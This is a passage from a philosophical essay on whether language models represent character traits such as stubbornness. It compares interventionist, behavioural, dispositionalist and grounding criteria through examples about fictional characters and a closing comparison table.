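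The correction must not alter the model's information about the narrator. Copying in activations from a version that says "sensible creature" would break this rule, because that version changes both the description and the woman. Harding objects more generally that such swaps show what the model would do if it had read a different text, not what it would do if it had read this one correctly.

In most texts, people whom a narrator calls stubborn are stubborn. A model may therefore link being called stubborn and being stubborn so tightly that no intervention can change one without the other. Harding accepts that in such cases it can be indeterminate which of the two an activation represents.

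The sparse autoencoder's feature may also be active by mistake when the model's own detector is not, which another commenter on the dialogue calls mismeasurement, as distinct from misrepresentation. Or the model may have failed to detect the narrator's irony, in which case correcting its representation of the narrator's tone would improve the prediction too. The missed irony would explain the error about Ines, but it would still be an error, just as a person who misses a joke can end up with a false belief about its target.

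### Traits as patterns of behaviour

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a model's traits by its behavioural tendencies, "in contrast to the internal states of a model". They score a list of inputs and responses, for example by the percentage of truthful answers, and define a trait as a particular score. A model shows the trait consistently if the mean squared deviation of its scores from that value is small.

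Ward and colleagues study the model's own traits, but a researcher could score its continuations about Marta in the same way. Suppose two models each write three batches of stories. Marta rejects advice 80% of the time in every batch from the first model, and 100%, 40% and 100% of the time in the batches from the second. Both average 80%. The mean squared deviation from that average is 0 for the first model and (20² + 40² + 20²) / 3 = 800 for the second, so only the first portrays her consistently.

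This approach needs no dictionaries and works on models whose activations are not public. It can also expose some shallow patterns. Ward and colleagues distinguish traits that stay stable over a conversation from "reflective" traits, which mirror the model's earlier behaviour in that conversation. If a model made Marta refuse advice only because the text so far contained many refusals, it would probably make her brother refuse too.

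A behavioural test covers only the situations somebody tries, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge for their question-answering tests, and very different mechanisms can pass it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. Judged only by behaviour, such a table could portray Marta perfectly.

Yetman argues that language models don't always work like lookup tables. In one experiment Yetman cites, researchers trained a model on Othello games but left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in tests that included the missing part. A more flexible table could handle new inputs by grouping similar ones. For example, it could translate "kitty" as *chaton* because the word shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that such groups are themselves representations.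 But the groups in this example represent letter pairs rather than cats, so it is easier to show that a model represents something than to show that it represents stubbornness in particular.

### Dispositions without a single unit

Some philosophers don't think even belief requires an internal representation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which focus on the internal states behind a belief, with dispositionalist ones, which define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the viable narrow versions of dispositionalism imply that AI agents built on language models have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel's wider version also counts dispositions to have experiences, so on his view AI systems could be at most borderline believers if they can't be conscious.

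On a narrow dispositionalist view, a model takes Marta to be stubborn if it reliably predicts that she will reject advice, explains her conduct as stubbornness and gives a low probability to her backing down, regardless of how it computes any of this.

Harding's conditions apply to whole patterns of activations, so they also allow a trait to have no unit of its own. Suppose ten directions each add 4 percentage points to the chance that Marta ignores the mechanic. Removing one lowers the chance only from 70% to 66%, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. Removing all ten lowers it to 30%, so together they could meet Harding's conditions.

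Under dispositionalism, a model can represent the trait even if it has no common pattern, only separate mechanisms for mechanics, doctors and brothers. An experiment could distinguish these cases, because a single intervention on a shared pattern should change how the model predicts Marta will respond to all three, while changing one separate mechanism should not affect the other two.

### Contact with real people

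A follower of Bender and Koller could accept that a feature meets all of Harding's conditions and still deny that it is about stubbornness, because the model learned it from text alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds that learning from text poses no special barrier if representation is a matter of carrying information. But it is hard to explain how a text-only model could carry information about people. Its activations might correlate with words that correlate with things, but Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past or fictional.

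Williams considers a different link, a structural match between a model's activations and something in the world. Such matches are too common to be enough for representation by themselves. A rat's place cells, which are active at particular locations, plausibly represent its surroundings because the rat uses the match to plan routes. Williams also warns that a match with the world can be a by-product of a match with something else. The geometry of trait directions could likewise be a by-product of how people use trait words. Williams still thinks text-only models may represent the world if they use such a match in a way that explains their success at a task.

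In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two requirements for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must have a causal link to the world, which can be indirect, and training must have selected it because of the information it carried. A language model's causal link runs through the people who wrote its training text, whose experience of the world shaped what they wrote. Most of us know about quarks and ancient cities through other people too. To show that the second requirement is met, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy. They are more tentative about whether training on prediction alone is enough, and find that case most convincing in formal domains such as board games. On their account, a model doesn't need cameras or a robot body to meet these requirements, and having them wouldn't be sufficient.

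When this argument is applied to stubbornness, selection is its weaker half. Fine-tuning probably rewards correct facts much more often than sound judgements of character, and character is less like a board game than most subjects are.

Wolfgang Stegemann, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's article, objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a longer causal chain would not change this. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that internal states can have content, which they say does not imply understanding. *What do Large Language Models Represent?* (Ruyant, 2025) takes an intermediate view, that models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production and not the world directly. On this view, a stubbornness feature would represent what is appropriate to write about a stubborn character.

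Nobody can meet Marta, so the demand for contact can only apply to the trait, which real people have. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) distinguishes representation that consists in inferences from representation that tracks the environment. A model could represent stubbornness in the first way, by inferring from ignored warnings that someone will later refuse, even if it didn't represent it in the second.

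### How the verdict depends on the criterion

The table applies four of the criteria to hypothetical models.

| What the model has | Carries information | Harding's conditions | Belief-like standards | Behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unused count of refusals, and erratic predictions about Marta | yes | no | no | no |
| A readable but unused trait feature, and good predictions by another route | yes | not for this feature | not for this feature | yes |
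| A feature that it uses and that can be wrong, but only for drivers | yes | yes, for stories about drivers | no, because it isn't uniform | only for drivers |
| A feature that is accurate, coherent, used and the same for everyone | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The demand for contact has no column because, in its strict form, it gives a text-only model the same answer in every row.

The criteria also lead to different conclusions about Ines. If carrying information is enough, the feature is accurate, because it indicates "stubborn, or ironically called stubborn", which is true of her. By Harding's conditions, the feature misrepresents her if correcting it improves the prediction. On the behavioural account, the prediction that she will go running is wrong, but this doesn't require any internal state to be wrong. For a strict sceptic, the model cannot misrepresent her stubbornness, because nothing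 inside it represents stubbornness.
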